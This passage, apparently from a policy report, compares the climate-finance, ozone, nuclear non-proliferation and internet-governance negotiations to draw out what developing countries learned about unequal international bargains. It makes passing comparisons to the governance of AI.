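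India's suspicion looks reasonable so far. New public climate-finance pledges fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). Rivera and colleagues calculate that 64 per cent of the climate finance governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to. The World Bank, which provided 42 per cent of African countries' climate finance from 2021 to 2024, abandoned its climate target this year.

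Small island states had been asking since the early 1990s for compensation for harm that no adaptation can prevent. Governments agreed to create a loss-and-damage fund in 2022, but rich countries had already insisted that the decision adopting the Paris Agreement rule out the agreement as a basis for liability. Contributions to the fund are voluntary. Power Shift Africa's *What did SB64 actually deliver?* reports that the fund's scale and future income were still undecided in June 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that a $20 million claim by Nepal would cover only 0.7 per cent of the country's flood costs. When Mottley demands that AI companies pay for the damage their agents do, she is asking for the kind of liability that developing countries never won in climate negotiations.

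### Antalya, November 2026

COP31, the 31st annual meeting under the Rio convention, was meant to end with an overarching agreement called the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a final draft that reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and aimed for electricity to supply 35 per cent of final energy use by 2035. The draft did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, although governments had agreed to do so at COP28 in 2023.

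The dispute over money had started on the first day, when rich countries refused African countries' request for a separate agenda item on tripling adaptation finance, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Push to Triple Adaptation Finance Left Off Official COP31 Agenda* (2026). The final draft promised to triple this finance by 2035, but it named no baseline or sum and no longer included a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. Their experience with the word "mobilise" had given African negotiators good reason to care about baselines.

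UN climate decisions need consensus, so a few determined objectors can stop one. At COP31, the European Union, Britain, Panama and several others rejected the draft cover deal. Ireland's minister, speaking for the EU, called it "unconscionable" to leave out fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026), an Inter Press Service report. An early draft had mentioned fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed stronger commitments, and later drafts dropped the words.

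Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They say the EU threatened to reject any text without a plan for leaving fossil fuels and pressed a developing country in a "threatening tone". They also say many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance.

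The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), by Jen Iris Allan, a researcher who watched the closing session, agrees that the African Group could support the texts while objecting to parts of them. Allan also thinks the press overstated the opposition to the pact. Around 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the fossil-fuel commitment, but far fewer objected in the session. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the EU's demand. The two figures add up to more than the number of countries in the talks, probably in part because some governments were willing to sign a letter recalling the 2023 commitment but did not want a new fossil-fuel plan in a formal decision.

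The missing fossil-fuel wording, not unpaid finance, was therefore the immediate cause of the pact's failure. A pact with the wording restored would probably have failed too, since oil producers and some of the larger developing-country groups opposed it. More adaptation money might have won over part of the African Group, but probably not Saudi Arabia. Finance did affect how much the pact was worth to poorer countries, and few of them had much reason to fight for it.

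The collapse was not total. Carbon Brief notes that governments adopted many separate decisions, though several were limited or procedural.

African delegates also complained about procedure. When Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, began the African Group's statement on the pact, the conference president, Murat Kurum, interrupted her to finish his own introduction, although he had just let the EU speak. The group's chair told Kurum that he had "not shown respect to a group of 54 countries". Later, the EU delegation walked out to talk to reporters while the Arab Group was speaking. *Africa disappointed with COP31 outcome over failure to deliver adaptation finance* (2026) reports Agyeman-Rawlings's argument that "ambition cannot be sustained by promises alone".

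### Why did the ozone bargain hold better?

| | Ozone | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing countries' duty | The same limits as rich countries, about ten years later | No targets under Kyoto, a self-chosen pledge under Paris |
| Money | Agreed extra costs of complying | $100 billion a year by 2020, then $300 billion by 2035 |
| Control of the money | A committee split equally between donors and recipients | Mostly donors and development banks |
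| If the money doesn't come | Protection from non-compliance proceedings while the parties decide what to do | No specific consequence |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals | None in the treaties |

The ozone problem was easier to solve than climate change. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms, steelworks and forests in every country. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out much cheaper than many had predicted, and some firms in developing countries profited from projects the Fund paid for.

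Cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals kept the payments small, which made donors' promises believable. In roughly its first two decades, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund provided about $2.5 billion, a fortieth of the $100 billion that rich countries had promised for climate in a single year. Donors could keep a promise of that size without a fight in parliament. It also helped that every three years a technical team estimates how much developing countries will need to comply, most recently in UNEP's *Report of the TEAP Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force* (2026), and governments then negotiate over that estimate. Climate negotiators picked a round number first and are still arguing about what counts towards it. Donors' legal duty to pay into the ozone fund was less clear, however, and Duval's *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (1999) is partly about whether contributions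 bind them at all.

Equal voting can't be the whole explanation, because climate negotiators won it too. The Green Climate Fund, set up in 2010, has a board split equally between developed and developing countries. But very little climate money passes through bodies like it. Of the $60.4 billion that Rivera and colleagues traced in 2024, only $1.6 billion came from international funds other than development banks.

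Scholars disagree about which factor mattered most. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, stressed scientific cooperation and patient diplomacy in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), gave more weight to American self-interest. The US government expected the ozone treaty to benefit Americans far more than it cost them, while estimates for Kyoto put the costs to Americans above the benefits. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that the trade limits made countries want to join once enough others had, and that payments to poorer countries made the limits acceptable.

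These accounts partly explain different things. Sunstein's is about why the United States led, which may well have been necessary, but it doesn't explain why India signed. The timing seems to favour funding as the explanation, since the trade limits had been in the treaty since 1987 and China and India joined only after the London meeting created the Fund. However, both joined before the ban on exports to non-parties was due to start in January 1993, so the approaching penalty may have influenced them too. Smaller countries that imported all their refrigerants had more to fear from a trade ban than China, which made its own. Nobody can separate these factors cleanly, because there are only two treaties to compare and cheap substitutes made both the payments and the trade ban easier to carry out.

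The EU recently introduced something like a trade penalty for emissions, although it is not part of any climate treaty. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the emissions released in making goods such as steel and cement. Chatterjee and Kung report that in Antalya many developing countries criticised such measures as unilateral. Developing countries had accepted a harsher measure, an outright ban on trade, in the ozone treaty negotiated at Montreal and London, but they had helped to negotiate that treaty, and it gave them a fund, ten extra years to comply and half the votes on spending.

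## What did the nuclear non-proliferation bargain teach them?

Unlike the ozone treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, put developing countries' duties first. States without nuclear weapons renounced them on joining and let inspectors check their compliance. In exchange, they got promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament, with no date or amount for either. Most developing countries accepted, and the argument over whether the nuclear powers kept their promises has lasted more than fifty years.

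### The terms of 1968

The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Any other country, even one that has built a bomb since then, can join only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

| Article | Who has the duty | The duty | Deadline or check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
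| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them | Applies on joining |
| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material | Inspection agreement due within 18 months of starting talks |
| IV | All parties able to help | To share peaceful nuclear technology | None |
| VI | All parties, including the five | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | None, beyond "an early date" for ending the arms race |

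The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, carries out the inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records, take samples, and place seals and cameras where the material is stored.

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) was the main attraction for poorer countries. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, with regard for the needs of developing areas. In practice, the supplier decides what is possible. Much of the help has come through IAEA technical cooperation, which covers cancer treatment and pest control as well as reactors. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Ford (2018), then a US assistant secretary of state, presented this cooperation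 as a benefit that the developing world gets from the non-proliferation system. But governments fund inspections through compulsory IAEA dues and technical cooperation mostly through voluntary contributions.

Some historians doubt that the treaty was a simple exchange. A round table in H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) describes the usual story, in which the nuclear powers offered technology and a promise to disarm in return for restraint, but argues that the two superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for less noble reasons. Both accounts are partly true. Washington and Moscow wanted the clauses on renouncing weapons and accepting inspections, while Mexico and other countries without the bomb pressed for stronger wording on technology and disarmament.

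Countries without nuclear weapons also had some leverage at first, because the treaty's initial term was only 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely rather than for fixed periods, under a deal that South Africa helped to broker. In return, they adopted a list of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After that, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold the next extension. The Middle East zone still does not exist, and a dispute over it caused the 2015 review conference to fail.

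### Why India refused

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its diplomats gave much the same public reasons for forty years. In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned countries persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. By May 1967 V. C. Trivedi, India's negotiator in Geneva, thought the draft did not meet that standard. He said that countries without the bomb could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not an "atomic apartheid" in their economic development.

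India objected that the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons while the five nuclear powers went on building theirs, and that it would require inspections only in countries without them. It also objected to the ban on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which American and Soviet engineers were then testing for jobs such as digging canals. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in April 1968 that India would follow its own judgement and the needs of its national security.

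Security probably mattered more to India than the speeches about fairness suggest. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. India sounded out the nuclear powers about guarantees of protection but got none it considered adequate. Even with a firm timetable for disarmament, India would have found it hard to sign a treaty that recognised China's weapons and forbade its own.

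India tested again in 1998, and Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2007 the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said that India had stayed out of the treaty because it was flawed and did not treat all states alike in verification. In September 2026 S. Jaishankar claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own AI models, a claim close to Trivedi's.

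Like India, Brazil stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, joining only in 1998. One of its leading diplomats, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, argued in the early 1970s that the treaty helped to freeze world power in the hands of those who already held it. In a later H-Diplo/ISSF round table, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks whether American policy had a North-South dimension, since the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed US officials in ways that British, French and Israeli weapons had not. Rivalry with communist China explains part of that difference, but not the reaction to India.

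### How the terms shifted

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that ran on heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Seven supplier states, none of them a developing country, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

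Suppliers worried most about two technologies. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, and the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they keep enriching it. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that in the 1970s the US objected to proposed sales of these technologies to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in each case blocked the sale or got tighter safeguards. Brazil and Pakistan had refused the treaty, but Iran had joined it and expected to benefit from Article IV. Suppliers could reply that the same article ties the right to peaceful use to the duty not to build weapons.

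In 1978 the US made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992. The rule added little burden for treaty members without weapons, because they already accepted such inspections. It hurt holdouts such as India and Pakistan, and so made treaty membership more valuable.

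Iraq's secret programme led to changes that did affect treaty members. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the IAEA inspected its declared sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders noticing. Miller judges it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the 1990–91 Gulf War ended the effort. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples there.

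Signing the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Brazil has refused. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil objected that its own duties had grown since 1968 while those of the nuclear powers had not. The case for the protocol is that earlier inspections missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that even the protocol's inspection powers have limits, because the IAEA has to promote nuclear power as well as police it and governments disagree on how to treat a suspected violator.

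President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have working plants. The suppliers' group did not go that far, but in 2011 it agreed on stricter criteria for such sales. Washington has also asked individual buyers to accept the "Gold Standard", which Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Under it, a country that wants American nuclear cooperation gives up making its own fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted this in 2009 and Taiwan followed. The State Department soon became uneasy about the term because it implied that its other agreements were worse. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) called these American requirements difficult and controversial.

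The biggest change in the terms came in 2008 and favoured India, which had refused them. After a 2005 agreement between Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and promised to continue its own pause on testing. In September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the 1992 rule, so it could import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

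The exemption did bring more Indian reactors under inspection, as the US and India argued. But countries that had renounced weapons decades earlier saw a nuclear-armed outsider get most of what Article IV had promised them. Staying out of the ozone treaty meant losing trade, whereas a large country that stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty got an exception after 34 years of restricted trade. India now has access to the market but still has no vote on the rules, because the suppliers' group decides by consensus and China and some other members object to India joining.

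### Why did guaranteed fuel not reassure them?

A country that gives up enrichment has to buy its fuel abroad. When Miller was writing, only twelve countries made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of them belonged to the suppliers' group. The IAEA and several governments therefore proposed supply assurances, so that buyers would not need their own plants.

Two broken arrangements made suppliers' later guarantees of nuclear fuel less believable to buyers, though the suppliers had reasons in both cases. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but stopped after a 1978 US law applied new conditions to the contract. Iran invested in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment plant, under the shah, but never received the enriched uranium it expected after the 1979 revolution.

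The IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained. A year earlier, eight developing countries had voted against a similar reserve in Russia. They suspected that guaranteed fuel supplies would be used to argue against their right to make their own fuel, although the board's text on the IAEA bank said members' rights would stay intact.

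The IAEA's fuel bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from a non-profit backed by the American investor Warren Buffett. A country can buy at the market price if its supply has failed, it can't find another seller, and the IAEA has no open questions about its safeguards.

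That last condition is reasonable, but it excludes the governments most likely to need the bank, because disputes over safeguards are a common reason suppliers stop deliveries. The bank also holds uranium rather than finished fuel, so a buyer would still need one of the few manufacturers to turn it into rods that fit its reactor. The bank made no sales in its first five years, which may only mean that the commercial market worked well.

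Other designs met the same suspicion. One plan, for an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Association, would have had states lease the sites of their fuel plants to an international body. *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance* (2011), the proposers' reply to a critic, denied that states would give up more sovereignty than they do under an ordinary international contract. That is probably legally correct, but a government that remembered Tarapur would have wanted to know who could end the contract.

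### Does peaceful help spread weapons?

If civilian nuclear help leads to bombs, suppliers were right to restrict it and the promise in Article IV was dangerous. Researchers have tested that link statistically and reached different answers.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made both more likely.

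The comparison is difficult because suppliers choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they mostly helped allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that concern about proliferation had little influence. These countries are often in dangerous regions and may want a bomb for that reason. Fuhrmann tried to account for threats, but a statistical measure captures only part of how threatened a government feels. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated his argument in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's research had linked the spread of weapons to a much narrower kind of help, namely transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

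*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available form of nuclear help. It found that countries receiving aid related to the fuel cycle (making, enriching or reprocessing fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This partly supports Fuhrmann, but it doesn't link aid for radiotherapy or pest control to weapons.

Hymans (2011) argues nearly the opposite, that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His main case is Tito's Yugoslavia, where contact with foreign laboratories made it easier for scientists to leave. We can't tell from one country how often this happens.

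Miller asked whether countries with a nuclear power reactor in operation or under construction were more likely to seek a bomb. He used data with one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. He compared how often countries with and without such reactors started weapons programmes, controlling for wealth, industry and security. He also examined which programmes succeeded and how the US reacted to them.

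| Miller's comparisons | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting reactors operating or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
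| Years of weapons work in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but it is based on about four new weapons programmes among countries with reactors and eleven among the rest. The difference shrank sharply once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. Seven of his nine statistical models estimated a negative effect, and none of the nine estimates was distinguishable from zero. He admits that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. One model is consistent with 40 per cent higher odds, far less than the sevenfold difference associated with industrial capacity.

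The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those on nuclear power signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a reactor. Miller left out research reactors and training, which are closer to what most poor countries received. It's quite possible that know-how makes a bomb easier to build and that running a large power programme makes a government more reluctant to try. The evidence gives suppliers good reason to guard enrichment and reprocessing, but much less reason to hold back power stations.

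Miller's explanation for his result is awkward for developing countries. He argues that nuclear power programmes attract foreign scrutiny and depend on imports that others can stop. In 1977, the US was pressing Taiwan over its weapons work. Most officials at one Taiwanese meeting said they had to give in because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless it dropped a reprocessing plant. If Miller is right, sharing the technology was fairly safe partly because buyers had no reliable guarantee of supply. A fuel bank that worked perfectly would have weakened that restraint, and schemes that offer countries chips in return for keeping AI safety rules could have the same problem.

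### Few bombs and a lasting grievance

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them now. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty and tested a weapon. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

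The NPT is not the only reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. American protection gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build them, and many treaty members never wanted them or could not have afforded them. Miller lists 28 countries that had power reactors and never pursued weapons. Developing countries also acted on their own initiative, as when Mexico led the effort for a 1967 treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America, a year before the NPT. They therefore object to the NPT's inequality while also sincerely opposing nuclear weapons.

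The grievance is mainly about Article VI. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, which the US and Russia can fairly cite as progress. But all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and no negotiations to eliminate them are under way.

Nuclear technology is also a grievance. Iran Daily, a government newspaper, complains that states without the bomb face suspicion for peaceful nuclear work they have a right to do. The IAEA has had specific reasons for suspecting Iran. The agency has now lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Tehran says war made inspections impossible. Other governments may still agree with the general complaint without trusting Iran.

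The parties review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document only if all agree. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without one, although its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts.

The immediate obstacle to consensus was a paragraph on Iran. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the parties could not agree to say that Iran had broken its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. Viet then asked them to adopt at least a procedural agreement on improving the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*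 (2026) reports that the US had insisted on the Iran wording, and criticises all five nuclear powers for refusing to compromise.

Most developing countries therefore did not cause the failure of the 2026 NPT Review Conference. They would also have gained little from an agreement, since the draft mostly reaffirmed promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, complains that three conferences in a row have failed to agree on "a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament". Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Governments at the conference still backed the treaty in general, and no government left it because of the failure. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, sees strong verbal support but weak follow-through.

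Many states without nuclear weapons have meanwhile written their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing or using them in any circumstances. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it took effect in 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and 25 more signatories, according to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a newsletter by a Japanese anti-nuclear campaigner. Most of these states are developing countries, and none has nuclear weapons.

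A South African presided over the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify the treaty. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". They adopted their declaration by consensus, which members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to do in May. Agreement was easier because the nuclear powers had stayed away.

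The parties also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The countries that tested the weapons have not joined the treaty, so it gives the victims no claim on them.

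## What did the fight over internet governance teach them?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five states a special status that none of them has given up. On the internet, only the United States had a special status, through a contract that it let expire in 2016. For more than a decade, many developing-country governments had wanted that status to end. They had also asked for money to connect their citizens and got very little, and they disagreed among themselves about how much power any government should have over the internet.

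### One contract and many bills

The domain-name system turns a name such as un.org into the numeric address that computers use. From 1998, ICANN, a Californian non-profit under contract to the US Commerce Department, was responsible for the master list of top-level domains, such as .com, or .ke for Kenya. The department approved each change to the list. There is no clear case of Washington removing a country's domain to punish it, but other governments disliked relying on its restraint.

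The other dispute was about cost. When someone in Paris phoned Dakar, the French phone company paid the Senegalese one for completing the call. Poor countries received more calls than they made, so these payments earned them foreign currency. The internet had no such rule. A provider in Dakar usually paid for the whole link to Europe or America, and phone income shrank as calls moved online.

### Geneva and Tunis

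Governments took both disputes to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. They settled neither dispute in Geneva and asked the Secretary-General to set up a separate group to study each one. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the domain-name system, and the United States refused.

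Pakistan's ambassador, Masood Khan, chaired the last talks on internet governance at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). They took seven full sessions in three days, according to a report in the WSIS records, and led to the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). In the agenda, governments called policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States", but also agreed that existing arrangements had worked effectively. They created the Internet Governance Forum, a regular meeting of governments, firms and civil society with "no oversight function".

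They also promised "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could carry out their roles in internet policy "on an equal footing". The promise did not cover day-to-day technical work. Many developing countries took it to mean a new process among governments, perhaps a new body. The United States and ICANN's supporters took it to mean that existing organisations should work more closely with governments. The text allows both readings, because both the Secretary-General and the "relevant organizations" were to start a process. Two UN working groups, the second of which finished in 2018, later failed to agree on recommendations for carrying out the promise.

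### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund at the Geneva summit, and it opened there in March 2005, according to the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil-society network. Its founders hoped that companies winning public contracts for digital equipment would give it 1 per cent of each contract's value. Governments meeting in Tunis welcomed the fund but made contributions voluntary. *One Country* reported that they did not agree on any new government funding mechanism.

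The fund raised an estimated $6.4 million in nearly four years, according to Kapya and Jaston's *The Status of the Global Digital Fund* (2017). That is a twenty-fifth of the ozone fund's first three-year budget. Its office closed in January 2009. Kapya and Jaston partly blame the "non-binding nature" of the financing, and say that most rich countries, the largest buyers of digital equipment, never supported the fund. GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* gives the same total and cites a 2020 estimate that universal broadband by 2030 would cost about $428 billion.

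### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, called governments to Dubai to update a 1988 treaty on international phone traffic. Most of the dispute was over proposals about money, control and access.

European phone companies wanted internet firms to pay the networks that delivered their traffic, and Egypt submitted a related proposal for Africa. Sharma reported in SciDev.Net that some African and Arab governments saw such payments as a way to fund broadband. *A Giant Step Backward or the Way Forward?* (Samarajiva, 2012) called both proposals "troubling". Samarajiva led LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan think tank, which argued that they would hurt poor countries. For example, a company that earned little from advertising to users in Mali might stop serving them to avoid paying.

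Delegates cut the detailed charging rules from the treaty and wrote a non-binding resolution instead. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 13* (2012), a rough transcript, records the argument over the draft. Cyprus, Sweden, Japan and Britain wanted to delete a passage on "reasonable compensation" for carrying traffic. When the American delegate objected that a large library of guidance on settling commercial disputes already existed, Burkina Faso's delegate answered that not everybody had access to those libraries. According to ITU's summary, *Conference concludes in Dubai*, the final wording omits compensation and leaves traffic payments to an ITU study group.

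Russia led the push for state control of the internet, with China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates as co-sponsors. Their leaked draft would have given states a sovereign right to "regulate the national Internet segment", according to Silicon UK's *WCIT*. It would have let countries block some internet locations and take over the allocation of addresses. The ITU said the sponsors had dropped the draft (The Moscow Times' *Internet Control Proposals Scrapped for Now* (2012)), though the Emirates denied this. The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* describes a version with Bahrain and Iraq as extra sponsors. Neither version got into the treaty. India kept clear of the draft, Brazil denied any part in it, and Egypt distanced itself from it.

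A non-binding resolution on the internet's growth did pass. At about half past one in the morning, the chairman asked delegates to raise their name plates to give him a sense of the room, then declared the resolution adopted. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*, reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected because the ITU normally decides by consensus.

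The break came that evening over one sentence in the treaty's preamble. The draft already committed states to respect human rights, and Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, asked to add a right for all member states to access international networks and services. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012) records the debate. Botswana's delegate said that a state could not offer its citizens online education or health services unless it had access itself. Togo's delegate challenged opponents to write the opposite into the treaty if they would not recognise the right. Sweden, Britain and the United States replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states.

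The chairman tried putting the clause in a separate paragraph, but Canada still objected. Iran then forced a vote, and the clause passed 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The American delegate announced at once that the United States would not sign. He objected mainly to the whole package, which he said brought internet policy into a treaty between governments.

The next day, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. Developing countries were on both sides, and their delegates gave different reasons.

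| Government | Signed on 14 December 2012? | Reason its delegates gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa, for the African Group | Yes | The 1988 rules had not involved developing countries |
| Egypt | Yes | The terms on charges and disputes would help developing countries |
| India | No | It needed to consult at home on the internet resolution |
| Kenya | No | The conference had not met aims that it set after consultations at home |
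| Costa Rica | No | Some provisions might exceed the treaty's proper scope |
| Peru | No | It had to consult its capital |

Of the 41 African delegations entitled to sign the WCIT-12 Final Acts, all but Kenya, Malawi and the Gambia did so. ITU's *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts* lists only three OECD members (South Korea, Mexico and Türkiye).

LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) attributes Kenya's decision not to sign the treaty to what it would lose if the internet stopped being seamless. The same reason probably applies to India and Costa Rica, since both sell services online. But Brazil also had a large internet economy, and it signed. Consultation may have mattered as much. Kenya and Costa Rica had both discussed the treaty widely before the conference, while other delegations may have represented mainly their telecoms ministries.

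The African Group won its vote, but the United States did not join the resulting treaty. The new rules took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 rules. The digital-rights network EDRi doubted that the treaty would make much practical difference to the internet (*WCIT*, 2012).

### India changes sides

In October 2011 India proposed a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies. Its 50 member governments would report to the General Assembly and oversee the organisations that run the internet's technical systems, with advice from groups representing firms, civil society, technical experts and international bodies. India presented this as a way of carrying out the Tunis promise. Critics, some of them Indian, called it a government takeover.

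In Dubai, India praised most of the treaty and objected to very little. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 13 Closing Ceremony* (2012) records its support for four of the five resolutions. India wanted to consult on the fifth, on the internet, but approved of its reference to a shared role for all stakeholders. In June 2015 the communications minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, told an ICANN meeting in Buenos Aires that India supported multistakeholder governance, in which governments share decisions with firms, engineers and civil society, but with a leading role for governments in security.

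Several things had changed. Indian technology firms and campaigners had opposed the 2011 plan, and the government elected in 2014 wanted foreign investment in digital services. Washington had also begun to address the main grievance, its contract with ICANN. In March 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, it announced that it would end the contract, on condition that no government-led body took over its role. India could therefore accept shared governance without accepting a permanent American privilege. It is uncertain how much each of these factors mattered, since governments seldom explain why they drop a proposal.

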